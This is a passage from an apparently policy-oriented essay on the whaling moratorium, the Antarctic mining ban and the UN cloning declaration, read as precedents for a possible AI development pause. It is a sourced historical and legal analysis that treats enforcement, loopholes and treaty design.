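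Other countries knew where the Soviet factory ships were, but they could not see the species, size and number of the whales on deck. In 1955 Norway suggested putting international observers on factory ships, but the whaling countries did not start doing so until 1972. Even then they mainly exchanged observers among themselves, with Japanese inspectors on Soviet ships and Soviet inspectors on Japanese ones. Most of the large-scale fraud stopped, although some falsification continued. This is fairly good evidence that having an observer on board reduces fraud, even if the observer comes from a country with similar interests.

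A complete ban should be easier to police than a quota because inspectors don't have to count the whales, but the moratorium's exceptions removed this advantage. Japan's scientific whaling kept legal meat on sale, and shoppers can't tell which species sliced meat comes from. In 1993 the geneticists Scott Baker and Stephen Palumbi bought whale products in Japanese shops. They copied the DNA on the spot with portable equipment because international rules on endangered species restricted the export of the meat. In *Which Whales Are Hunted?* (1994), they reported that most of the meat came from minke whales, as the permits would suggest, but some came from fin whales, a humpback and dolphins. The tests could not establish when the animals had died, so some of the meat may have been old frozen stock or legal imports.

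Baker and other colleagues later extended the method in South Korea, where fishermen may sell whales that accidentally drown in their nets. By checking how often products from the same whale turned up in repeated purchases, they estimated that about 827 minke whales had passed through the markets between 1999 and 2003, while the government had reported 458. Nobody has uncovered fraud on the Soviet scale since 1986, and it would be hard to hide with so few ships left. But independent checks are still patchy. Norway relies on electronic reports from its whaling vessels and does not require independent monitors on board, according to *Norway Reopens Annual Whale Hunt Despite Pressure to End Commercial Whaling*.

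### Objections, and American pressure

Four governments objected to the moratorium. Peru was the first to withdraw its objection, within a year, after the Commission let it keep most of its quota until the ban began. The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987 but kept its objection, which Russia inherited.

The United States could penalize countries that kept whaling under an objection. Under two American laws, described in the 1982 congressional review, the Secretary of Commerce could certify that a country was diminishing the effectiveness of a conservation agreement. That country then automatically lost at least half of its fishing allocation within 200 miles of the American coast, and the president could also ban some or all of its fish exports to the United States. The fish that Japanese boats caught off Alaska were worth far more than what Japan earned from whales. In 1984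 Japan agreed to give up commercial whaling by 1988 and withdraw its objection, and the Reagan administration agreed not to certify Japan. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required certification. In 1986 the Supreme Court sided with the administration by five votes to four.

Japan withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988, giving up its legal right to hunt commercially in return for access to the fishing grounds off Alaska. By then American boats were taking over those grounds and foreign allocations were disappearing, so Japan soon lost its access anyway. The threat to cut Japan's allocation had worked earlier, but when the United States certified Japan in 1988 over its new scientific whaling, there was almost no allocation left to cut. The United States also certified Norway and Iceland at various times but did not impose trade sanctions on either.

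Norway kept its objection to the moratorium. It stopped commercial whaling after 1987, killed some whales for research, and resumed the commercial hunt in 1993. The International Whaling Commission could only protest. Its *Resolution 1998-1* (1998) notes that members had called on Norway to stop in several earlier years and that Norway had raised its quota again.

Iceland opted out of the moratorium twenty years after the deadline, by leaving the Commission and rejoining. Its parliament had decided in 1983, by a single vote, not to object, so the moratorium applied to Iceland. The country hunted under scientific permits for four years and left the Commission in 1992. When it applied to return, it attached a reservation to paragraph 10(e). Other members twice refused to accept the reservation, then admitted Iceland in October 2002 by one vote, with Iceland itself voting. Eighteen governments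 objected to the reservation, but Iceland has relied on it to hunt commercially since 2006.

### Whaling for science

Japan no longer had an objection in place, so it used Article VIII. In 1987 it proposed to kill more than 800 minke whales a year in the Antarctic for research, then reduced the plan to 300. In a postal ballot, members voted 19 to 6, with 2 abstentions, to urge Japan to stop, according to The Press' *Whaling ballot* (1988). Japan went ahead. The Commission also rejected Japan's request for a commercial quota for coastal villages that had depended on whaling. At the 1989 meeting, Japan's delegate said that the moratorium was causing "a lot of suffering", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium*.

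Japan expanded its research whaling programme in 2005, planning to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each year. Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010. The Court had not ruled on the merits of Australia's 1973 case against France over nuclear fallout, but it did rule on this one. In March 2014 it found, by twelve votes to four, that Japan had not granted the programme's permits "for purposes of scientific research".

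The judges accepted that the programme involved some science. They asked whether its design and execution were reasonable for achieving its stated aims, and refused to leave the answer to Japan alone. Japan had not properly explained why it needed so many whales or whether it could use methods that did not kill them. Its catch of about 3,600 minke whales, 18 fin whales and no humpbacks bore little relation to the plan, yet it claimed that the research was on course. It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

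The judgment reduced the hunt but did not end it. Japan complied and skipped a season, then returned in late 2015 with a new programme to take 333 minke whales a year. By then it had also withdrawn its consent for the Court to hear further cases about the sea's living resources. Still, a tribunal outside the Commission had limited an exception that the convention's text appears to leave to each government, something no majority in the Commission had managed to do.

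### Japan's departure

At the Commission's 2018 meeting in Brazil, Japan proposed to allow whaling on abundant stocks and make it easier to change the Schedule. Members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. They also adopted a declaration that killing whales for research was unnecessary and that the Commission's role included the recovery of whale populations. Japan announced in December that it would leave the Commission, and had left by July 2019.

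After leaving the Commission, Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. In the short run, this gave opponents of whaling the end to Antarctic hunting that they had wanted for thirty years, but the Commission lost its say over Japan's hunt, which has since grown. In 2024 Japan added fin whales, the second-largest species on Earth, to its catch, and the Lima resolution was partly a response to this.

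Japan had a serious grievance, because it had joined a body created to keep whaling going, and that body had stopped reviewing whether whaling could resume. The whaling countries argue that the Commission was set up for conservation, which in 1946 meant using whales without exhausting them, and has turned to prohibition. The convention's preamble supports their argument, and so does Article V, since the Commission's own scientists produced a method for setting safe limits and the Commission never applied it. *Whaling advice in 2026*, from Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, uses that method to recommend catching no more than 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales this year.

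Supporters of the moratorium can reply that the convention lets members change the Schedule as their views change, and that the Court called the convention an evolving instrument in 2014. They can also point out that the whaling countries had used the three-quarters rule and the right to object to resist lower quotas until several species were nearly gone. And catch limits work only if whalers keep to them, which the Soviet records gave reason to doubt. These arguments are strong for strict inspection but much weaker for a permanent ban on hunting abundant minke whales. Many governments oppose that hunt because they think killing whales is wrong. They are entitled to that view, but the 1982 decision did not require the whaling countries to accept it.

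The dispute continued in Hobart, Australia, in the autumn of 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial hunting, but it was no longer under consideration by the last day, according to Alberts's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). *IWC70*, from the Swiss-based campaign group OceanCare, accused Antigua and its allies of also trying to block the Commission's budget. The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary failed again, this time by four votes, with supporters such as Finland and Luxembourg absent, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). Each side can stop the other from changing the Schedule, which keeps the moratorium in place.

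### How much the ban achieved

The number of whales killed fell steeply after the moratorium, but roughly four-fifths of the decline since the early 1960s came before the 1982 vote. The reported catch was about 66,000 in 1961/62, and the commercial limits in force in 1982 allowed about 14,000. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), a campaign group, counted 38,539 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, or about 1,200 a year, including those taken for research. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) put the total above 44,000 by August 2024, which implies about 900 a year since the earlier count.

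Most of the earlier decline in whaling happened because large whales were becoming scarce and demand was falling, as vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine and soap. Britain gave up Antarctic whaling in 1963, and Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978. Both countries campaigned against commercial whaling after their own industries had ended.

But falling demand does not explain the decline in hunting of the Antarctic minke whale, a smaller species that whalers had largely ignored until the bigger ones became scarce. In 1981/82 the Japanese and Soviet fleets each had a quota of 3,577, and together they took all 7,154. Fleets that filled their quotas would probably have kept whaling, so the moratorium, backed by American pressure, made a large difference to this hunt. It accounted for about half of the commercial limit in 1982, and by the end of the decade only Japan's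 research catch of a few hundred whales remained.

The moratorium contributed less to the recovery of the most endangered species than its supporters often claim. Some 50,000 humpbacks were making the annual journey to their Antarctic feeding grounds in 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But the Commission had protected southern humpbacks since 1963 and blue whales since the mid-1960s. Their numbers began to recover once Soviet fleets stopped killing them illegally, and most of that killing had ended by the time the moratorium began. Blue whales breed slowly and remain far below their original numbers. The moratorium did help these species indirectly by removing most factory ships from the ocean, which left fewer opportunities to kill protected whales unnoticed.

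Demand now limits whaling in Norway more than any rule does. Norwegian whalers killed 429 minke whales in 2025, less than a third of the number allowed, according to ORCA's *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*. The country's Institute of Marine Research recommended a quota of 1,641 for 2026, which included unused quotas from the previous four years, while an advisory board preferred 1,152. The government raised the quota and has no plans to end the hunt, as Kehayova (2026) reported in November in *Hvorfor fortsetter Norge å fange hval?*.

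Iceland's government, which has a majority in parliament, plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). The country's only remaining whaling company stayed in port in 2025, blaming poor prices in Japan, then caught 80 fin whales by 9 September 2026. Icelandic campaigners have protested for years about the suffering of harpooned whales. A ban would end whaling that the Commission could not prohibit while Iceland had its reservation to the moratorium.

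## The ban on mining in Antarctica

Governments agreed in 1991 to ban mining in Antarctica before any mining industry existed there, whereas the International Whaling Commission voted to stop an industry that was already operating. The ban took effect in 1998, and no country has openly broken it since. The main dispute is over a Russian ship that has spent many summers looking for signs of oil and gas under the seabed, which Russia describes as scientific research.

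### Frozen claims and open stations

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised nobody's claim but reserved the right to make their own. Under Article IV, as quoted by the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020), no country may make a new claim while the treaty is in force, and nothing a country does in Antarctica during that time can strengthen or weaken an existing one.

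The Antarctic Treaty applies to the area south of 60 degrees south. It was signed almost four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty and forbids nuclear explosions in that area, but it doesn't mention mining. Countries that carry out substantial research on the continent can become consultative parties. There were 12 at first, 26 by 1991 and 29 by 2016. They make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

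Each consultative party may also send observers to inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union, which had much less to hide in Antarctica than at home, accepted this while it was demanding a veto over inspections of suspected nuclear tests on its own territory.

### Restraint while governments wrote the rules

Interest in Antarctic minerals grew in 1973, when an American research ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea and the price of oil rose steeply. Mining threatened to reopen the question of ownership, because a country with a claim would expect to license and tax mines, and others would dispute its right to do so. In 1977 the consultative parties urged their citizens and all other states not to explore for or extract minerals while governments made progress on agreed rules.

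This restraint was voluntary and had no fixed end date. Like the nuclear moratorium of 1958, it depended on continuing negotiations, but it lasted until the ban replaced it two decades later. Nobody had to dismantle anything to comply, and no government had a drilling programme ready to start, whereas the Soviets had prepared a series of nuclear tests by 1961. The restraint also kept companies from acquiring interests that the negotiators would have had to protect.

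Negotiators took six years to agree on the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which they adopted in Wellington on 2 June 1988. It would have allowed mining in three stages. A company could start prospecting, for example by surveying from a ship, once its government had notified the others. Before exploration, which included drilling to assess a particular deposit, every member of a new commission had to agree to open the area, and a smaller committee then had to approve the plan. Commercial extraction needed a further approval. The convention's preamble acknowledged that these activities could harm the environment.

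Supporters thought it safer to settle the rules before anyone made a discovery worth fighting over. Critics replied that the convention would encourage mining by offering companies secure legal rights, which nobody could otherwise give them while the territorial claims were frozen.

### Two oil spills and an Australian refusal

The convention could enter into force only if every country with a territorial claim joined. Australia claims about two-fifths of the continent, and in May 1989 its prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that it would not sign. He acted against his officials' advice and under pressure at home and abroad, including from the opposition leader, John Howard, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*. Tracey's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* recounts that France also refused, and that the two governments pushed instead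 for an agreement to protect the whole Antarctic environment. No state ever ratified the convention, according to *The Antarctic Treaty System*, an American handbook. The condition for entry into force stopped an agreement that would have permitted mining, whereas a similarly demanding condition has held up the comprehensive test ban for thirty years.

Two spills had just made the danger easy to picture. On 28 January 1989 the *Bahia Paraiso*, an Argentine supply ship, ran aground near an American station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked about 600,000 litres of fuel, mostly diesel. Eight weeks later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 40 million litres of crude oil off Alaska. Crews there struggled to clean it up even with ports and towns nearby, which Antarctica lacks.

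Campaigners were ready to use the opportunity. Greenpeace had run its own Antarctic base since 1987, and the French ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau collected more than a million signatures against the convention. William Muntean's CSIS analysis, *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, credits the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, with leading the fight for a ban.

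Governments had little to lose by refusing, because expected profits were low. Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, even objected that the convention did not guarantee Australia any royalties from land it claimed. The spills explain why opinion moved so quickly, but they would probably have had less effect on governments with a working oil field to protect. In Alaska, the *Exxon Valdez* disaster helped defeat plans to drill in a wildlife refuge but did not stop production at existing fields.

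Governments that had backed the convention changed their minds over the next two years. In 1990 the US Congress banned Americans from mining in Antarctica or financing others who did. The consultative parties adopted the Madrid Protocol on 4 October 1991. It could not take effect until all 26 had ratified it, and it entered into force on 14 January 1998.

### What Article 7 forbids, and how Article 25 could change it

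Article 7 of the Protocol reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The wording is broad enough to cover searching for minerals as well as extracting them. But the Protocol does not define scientific research (Centre for International Law, *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991). Article 24 bars reservations, so no party can exempt itself as Iceland did from the whaling moratorium.

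Article 25 governs changes. Until 2048 the parties can amend the Protocol only if all the consultative parties agree, according to the explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). A second route opens on 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force:

1. Any consultative party may demand a conference to review the Protocol.
2. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. Three-quarters of 26 is 19.5, so at least 20 of them must agree.
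3. The amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all of the original 26.

An amendment to lift the mining ban must include binding rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The ban continues until those rules are in force. In effect, governments would have to negotiate a new version of the convention they abandoned in 1989. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, introducing such rules would require consensus.

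The ban therefore does not expire in 2048, although people often claim it does. It stays in place if nobody asks for a conference that year, or if a conference meets and fails to agree. The whaling moratorium survives deadlock in the Commission in much the same way. The conference route makes an amendment easier to adopt but hardly easier to bring into force, because each of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991 keeps a veto. Only the few that became consultative parties later lose theirs.

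Governments have tried to correct the mistaken belief that the mining ban expires in 2048. According to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctica* (2016), the 29 consultative parties unanimously promised that year to keep the ban, in a resolution that the United States initiated partly in response to reports that it would expire. They repeated the promise at Helsinki in 2023, in a declaration that also warned against this misconception, the South African news outlet Daily Maverick reported.

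The Protocol contains an exit clause, which the United States demanded in 1991. An earlier draft would have let a single country keep the ban in place forever, and the Bush administration refused to sign it. Under the compromise, if a conference adopts an amendment to lift the ban but the amendment is not in force three years later, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years after that. If a conference adopted such an amendment in 2048 and it did not come into force, the first parties could leave in 2053.

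No country can use this exit alone, because it becomes available only after at least 20 of the original 26 have voted for an amendment. Seven of them can therefore block it. The 1963 test ban, by contrast, lets any party leave on its own judgement. Klaus Dodds, a professor of geopolitics, told British MPs in February 2024 that international law would eventually allow any signatory to leave the ban and the wider treaty, according to Daily Maverick's *Westminster hears of simmering Antarctic ‘mining’ threat via Cape Town*. A government could still break the rules and leave, but it would have weaker legal grounds than under most treaties.

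Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, has proposed ways to make the ban unchangeable, which would remove the remaining uncertainty about 2048. In 1991, however, the United States might not have signed a ban that didn't allow withdrawal, and the Protocol could not have entered into force without the United States.

### Who would notice a mine?

A mine or an oil platform would be very hard to hide. Only about 5,000 people live in the region in summer and 1,500 in winter, and it has no commercial ports, airports or hospitals. An operator would have to build much of this infrastructure, supply the site by sea and sell what it produced, and satellites could see the construction and the shipping.

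Inspectors could help establish what a suspicious installation was for. The Protocol requires governments to show them environmental records as well as buildings and equipment. The inspected government can comment on the inspectors' report before it becomes public. But inspections are infrequent. In a typical season one or two governments organise a tour of a small share of the stations, and in some seasons none do. The treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires but no administrative body to oversee how members carry it out, as NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes.

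The inspection right also has a large gap at sea. Observers may board ships only where they load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica, and Article VI of the treaty preserves every state's rights on the high seas (official text from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, 1961). Inspectors therefore cannot board a ship that surveys the seabed, where Russia has been looking for oil, and sails home without calling at a station.

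### Russian science or Russian prospecting?

The *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* belongs to a subsidiary of Rosgeo, Russia's state-owned mineral exploration company. The ship tows up to 18 airguns, which fire bursts of compressed air into the water. Some of the sound bounces back from each boundary between layers of rock in the seabed. Sensors record the echoes, and computers turn their arrival times into a picture of the layers. Geologists use these pictures to work out how continents broke apart, and oil companies use them to find where oil may have collected.

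The same data can serve both science and prospecting. In 2025, a paper led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute used measurements the *Karpinsky* had made in 1994 to help explain the origin of an underwater plateau (Walters, 2025, *Westminster moves to counter Russian 'mining' in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe*). An inspector on deck could not have told from the equipment alone whether the crew were doing science or prospecting.

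Rosgeo said in 2020 that its survey that year was meant "to assess the oil- and gas-bearing prospects of the Antarctic shelf", as quoted in PBS's *‘Gentleman’s Agreement’* (2022). That is close to the 1988 convention's definition of prospecting, a search for areas with mineral potential "for possible exploration and development". The convention never took effect, but its definition is good evidence of what these governments understood by "prospecting".

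Rosgeo estimated the potential resources at 70 billion tonnes, or about 500 billion barrels, roughly 14 years of world oil consumption. It did not say how much could be recovered, and a seismic survey cannot confirm that oil is present. The headline of City AM's *Russia finds huge oil and gas reserves in British Antarctic territory* wrongly presented the estimate as a discovery and misstated the location. The Maritime Executive's *UK's Parliament Probes Russian Oil Exploration in Antarctica* reported that the 2020 survey covered waters off Queen Maud Land, which Norway claims. Daily Maverick's *Russia’s Antarctic ‘prospecting’ links via SA warrant deeper scrutiny* (2024) reported that Rosgeo had separately returned to the Weddell Sea, part of which Britain claims, at least six times since 2011.

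The Environmental Audit Committee's *The UK and the Antarctic Environment* (2024) transcribes a hearing on 8 May 2024 at which British MPs questioned two ministers and Jane Rumble, the head of the foreign ministry's polar department. One of the ministers, David Rutley, assured the MPs that Russia was doing science. Rumble said there was no evidence of a breach and that Russia had given assurances at treaty meetings multiple times, but Walters could find only one in the records, from 2002. Rumble also said that extraction would need different equipment, so a survey could not simply turn into mining. That is a good reason not to expect drilling to start suddenly, but the surveys themselves might still break Article 7.

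Rosgeo replied later that month that its surveys were lawful research, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024). But the committee concluded in its June 2025 report that prospecting falls under the ban, and that the "nature and intent" of the surveys cast doubt on Russia's compliance. It wanted Russia to disclose all the data. The committee's summary, which Battle Updates reposted, was more cautious and qualified its mention of environmental harm with "if substantiated". In September the government agreed to press Russia to reaffirm the ban on mining and prospecting, according to the committee's notice on *The UK and the Antarctic environment*.

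Publication is a practical test of whether a survey is science or prospecting, because the Antarctic Treaty requires scientists to make their results freely available, while a prospector has reason to keep them private. Russia does poorly on this test. After protests in Cape Town in the 2022–23 season, Rosgeo's subsidiary stopped posting regular reports on its expeditions. In *Antarctica*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Doughty (2025) pointed to advance notices and environmental assessments as the means of scrutiny. But according to Walters, Russia had not filed an assessment for the *Karpinsky* since 2001. Together with Rosgeo's own statements, this makes a strong case that at least some of the surveys are prospecting, even if they also produce useful science.

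A Russian document presented at the annual treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026 stated that the *Karpinsky* had carried out seismic work in the 2024–25 season in the Bellingshausen Sea and off Marie Byrd Land, the one large area that no country claims. But Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026) reports that the ship's tracking signals placed it around St Petersburg throughout that season. The Estonian navy also said that, according to its surveillance, the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024.

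According to Daily Maverick, the ship probably faked its position. It had sent false signals before, as an Estonian official confirmed in September 2024. But the navy's statement was not based only on what the ship reported, so the Russian document could also be wrong. If the document is right, a ship under American sanctions surveyed the Antarctic seabed for a season with no public sign that others had noticed, and they learned of it from Russia a year later.

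No government at the Hiroshima meeting submitted a paper about the surveys. Criticism has come mostly from outside the meetings. Britain's Antarctic strategy of December 2025 has a chapter on countering mining, and in February 2026 the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee accused Russia of breaking Antarctic law. *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the parties did publish the minutes of the closed meeting in record time, after a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

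Governments have a stronger option that they have not used against Russia. Any party to the Protocol can ask another for consultations about the meaning of Article 7. If after 12 months they have not agreed on how to resolve the dispute, either can take it to a tribunal of three arbitrators, or to the International Court of Justice if both have chosen that court. A government cannot stop the arbitration by refusing to appear, and the award is binding. Arbitrators could examine whether the surveys' design and secrecy fit their scientific aims, much as the Court examined Japan's research whaling in 2014. Russia's critics may fear that losing would make the surveys look legitimate, or that Russia would retaliate by blocking other decisions that need its consent.

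### Has anyone wanted to mine?

The ban may have held only because nobody has found Antarctic mining worthwhile. CSIS cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that oil would have to cost more than $200 a barrel for production there to be profitable. The highest price ever was about $150, in 2008. Ice up to three miles thick covers more than 98 percent of the land. Sea ice spreads from about one million square miles in February to almost seven million in September, and icebergs the size of small countries could wreck a platform. Muntean considers these natural obstacles much more important than the legal ones.

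Antarctic law helps keep mining unprofitable. A company could not own an Antarctic deposit or keep rival countries' inspectors away from it, so it has little reason to pay for technology that might lower the cost of mining there. The 1988 convention would have given companies more reason to invest. Governments also acted before there were workers, investors or towns that depended on Antarctic mining and might have opposed a ban. Advocates of an AI pause can make the same case for acting early on abilities that no company yet sells, but frontier AI as a whole already has a large industry behind it.

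Governments treated Antarctic minerals as potentially valuable. They spent six years negotiating rules for mining, and the United States insisted on a way to withdraw from the ban. But they gave up only a chance of future income, and no government has yet had an Antarctic deposit it could mine at a profit.

Muntean warns that a state-owned company might mine anyway if its government cared little about reputation or the environment. Rosgeo's subsidiary has not proposed to mine, but in 2017 it wrote that its Antarctic work guaranteed Russia's "full participation in any form of possible future development" of the continent's minerals.

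## The United Nations declaration on human cloning

When governments took up human cloning in 2001, almost all of them already agreed that nobody should produce a cloned child, but they failed to write a treaty. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, and many of the countries with the most advanced laboratories voted against it. No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, so the case can be used to study what holds people back without a binding global rule.

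### From a body cell to a lamb

The method at issue is somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than an egg or sperm, and its nucleus holds nearly all its DNA. In 1996 a team near Edinburgh used the method to produce Dolly the sheep, the first mammal to develop from an adult's cell. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, described the steps:

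1. They grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe, then starved them of nutrients for five days so that they stopped dividing.
2. They took unfertilised eggs from ewes of another breed and removed the eggs' own chromosomes.
3. They put an udder cell next to each emptied egg and applied electric pulses, which fused the two and made the egg start developing as if a sperm had fertilised it.
4. They let the embryos grow for six days inside the tied-off oviducts of sheep, then moved the ones that had developed normally into the wombs of other ewes.

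The team that cloned Dolly began with 434 eggs, according to Oxford University Press' *Genomic equivalence and cloning*, and 277 of them fused with a donor cell. Only 29 embryos developed far enough to transfer. They went into 13 ewes, one of which became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly, a success rate of one lamb from 277 embryos, or 0.36 percent. The team also cloned sheep from the cells of a fetus and an embryo. Across all three experiments, 62 percent of the fetuses detected by ultrasound died before birth, compared with about 6 percent after natural mating.

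A laboratory could use a cloned human embryo in two ways. In reproductive cloning, a doctor transfers the embryo to a woman's womb in the hope that a child will be born. In research cloning, also known as therapeutic cloning, scientists stop after five or six days and remove the embryo's inner cells, which destroys it. They grow these cells into stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body and genetically match the person who donated the nucleus. The laboratory work is the same in both cases until the embryo is transferred or destroyed. Langlois (2017) points out in *The global governance of human cloning* that research cloning is also reproductive for people who believe that human life begins at fertilisation.

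### A treaty lost over its scope

France and Germany proposed in 2001 that the United Nations negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning only and leave research cloning for later. The General Assembly set up a committee that December. The United States and Spain wanted to ban both kinds, and Costa Rica drafted a convention that would have made all human cloning a crime, according to *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws around the world.

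By the autumn of 2003 the two camps had rival resolutions. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists 45 sponsors for the total ban and 14 for a Belgian text that would have allowed research cloning. The 14 included Britain, China and Japan.

Supporters of the total ban objected on moral grounds to making embryos in order to destroy them. The American adviser Susan Moore told delegates that research cloning turned human life into a commodity, and that a partial ban was therefore "unacceptable", as quoted in The Scientist's *UN delays cloning vote*. Supporters also argued that if laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos, a doctor could transfer one to a patient in private, and no government would force her to end the pregnancy. A ban on making the embryos would stop the process earlier, while inspectors could still act.

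The Washington Times (2003) noted that the United States' resolution would have led to a ban tougher than American law. The House of Representatives had passed a total ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never did, because senators who opposed cloning to produce children disagreed about cloning for research, much as the diplomats did.

On 6 November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years. Islamic countries said they needed more time to study it. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. France and Germany voted to postpone the treaty they had asked for, presumably because they expected to lose to the wider draft. Progress Educational Trust's *UN to revisit cloning in one year* reports that in December supporters of a total ban planned to force another vote, and delegates agreed on a one-year delay instead.

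One more vote for the total ban would not have produced an effective treaty. The delegates were deciding only what to negotiate, and Britain had announced that it would neither sign nor help draft a treaty against research cloning, according to WWRN's *UN Delays Work on Human Cloning Treaty for a Year*. Other countries that wanted the research would probably have stayed out too, and the General Assembly cannot bind a state to a treaty by outvoting it.

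The narrow treaty had much better prospects. It would have left each government free to ban research cloning at home, as Namibia's delegate argued in October 2004. Its opponents feared that a treaty against only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning, a serious concern for governments that regarded research cloning as killing. But by holding out for the wider ban, they gave up a binding rule against reproductive cloning, which everyone rejected, and stopped no research in the countries that wanted to do it. Drafters of an AI pause face a similar choice about how much AI development to cover.

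### What the declaration asked for

In November 2004 delegates gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration that Italy had proposed. Its central paragraph asks governments to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which makes the sentence a call to ban all human cloning. It can also mean "to the extent that", which lets each government decide which forms violate human dignity.

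Supporters of the declaration interpreted it differently. When the Assembly's legal committee approved it in February 2005, the United States welcomed a call to prohibit all human cloning, while Russia, which also voted in favour, hoped that states would ban reproductive cloning and allow research (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). The committee rejected a Belgian amendment to replace the central paragraph by 55 votes to 52. Belgium did add a line to the preamble that names reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity, although 47 countries voted against it. The declaration mentions reproductive cloning nowhere else.

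The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March with the support of 84 of its 191 members, or only 44 percent. France and Germany had started the process, but France voted against the declaration and Germany voted in favour. Spain, which had sponsored the total ban in 2003, voted no after a change of government.

Most of the 34 countries that voted no objected to the threat to research. Britain's delegate told the committee that his government could not in good faith support wording that others might interpret as a total ban. China called the language vague. South Korea's delegate argued that each state should decide what "human life" means. Singapore's delegate complained that those who wanted to ban useful medical research had "hijacked" the shared concern about cloned children. Norway and Canada voted no even though they prohibited both kinds of cloning. Norway saw no merit in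 a nonbinding declaration, and Canada objected that the talks had strayed into reproductive rights.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, tried to revive the treaty. A working group of its independent experts recommended a binding convention in 2008, withdrew the idea in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. Government delegates, including those from the United States, Germany and Brazil, resisted, and the agency dropped the matter in 2011. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, reports that one expert asked why Germany and Brazil considered a treaty premature in 2010 when they had thought it timely in 2001. The experts called for a binding ban again in 2015, and the delegates were more receptive, but no negotiations followed.

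### Research cloning after 2005

Countries that allowed research cloning continued it. Britain had licensed a team in Newcastle to clone human embryos in 2004 and gave Wilmut a licence in February 2005, a month before the General Assembly voted. In South Korea, Hwang Woo-suk had announced in 2004 that he had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. His team had used more than 2,000 human eggs, but investigators at his university found in January 2006 that he had fabricated the result.

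A team at Oregon Health & Science University finally obtained such cells in 2013. The work was legal there, though the researchers could not use federal money. In South Korea, Lee, Lee and colleagues used frozen eggs and umbilical cord blood to make stem cells from cloned embryos (*Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells*, 2020). They chose donor cells with an immune type that would suit many patients, so doctors might not need to clone an embryo for each patient.

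By then far fewer scientists wanted to clone embryos. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by activating four genes, and in 2007 his team did the same with human cells. As *Plasticity of Cells and Ex Vivo Production of Red Blood Cells* notes, this method needs neither embryos nor eggs, which are very hard to obtain. Wilmut gave up his plans for human cloning research in 2007 and switched to Yamanaka's approach. Within three years of the declaration, scientists had a less controversial way to do much of what research cloning was for. If the diplomats had left research cloning out of the treaty, as France and Germany suggested, the dispute might have largely resolved itself.

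### Clonaid, and how anyone would know

On 27 December 2002 the company Clonaid announced that a cloned girl named Eve had been born the day before. The Raëlian movement, a religious group which teaches that extraterrestrials created life on Earth, had founded Clonaid. The company claimed to have cloned the girl from her mother, and its director, Brigitte Boisselier, promised that independent experts would test the DNA of both. A lawyer in Florida then asked a court to appoint a guardian for the baby, and Boisselier said the parents no longer wanted the test. The journalist who was to organise the test gave up in January and suggested the story might be a hoax. Clonaid later announced more births but never produced a child or a DNA sample.

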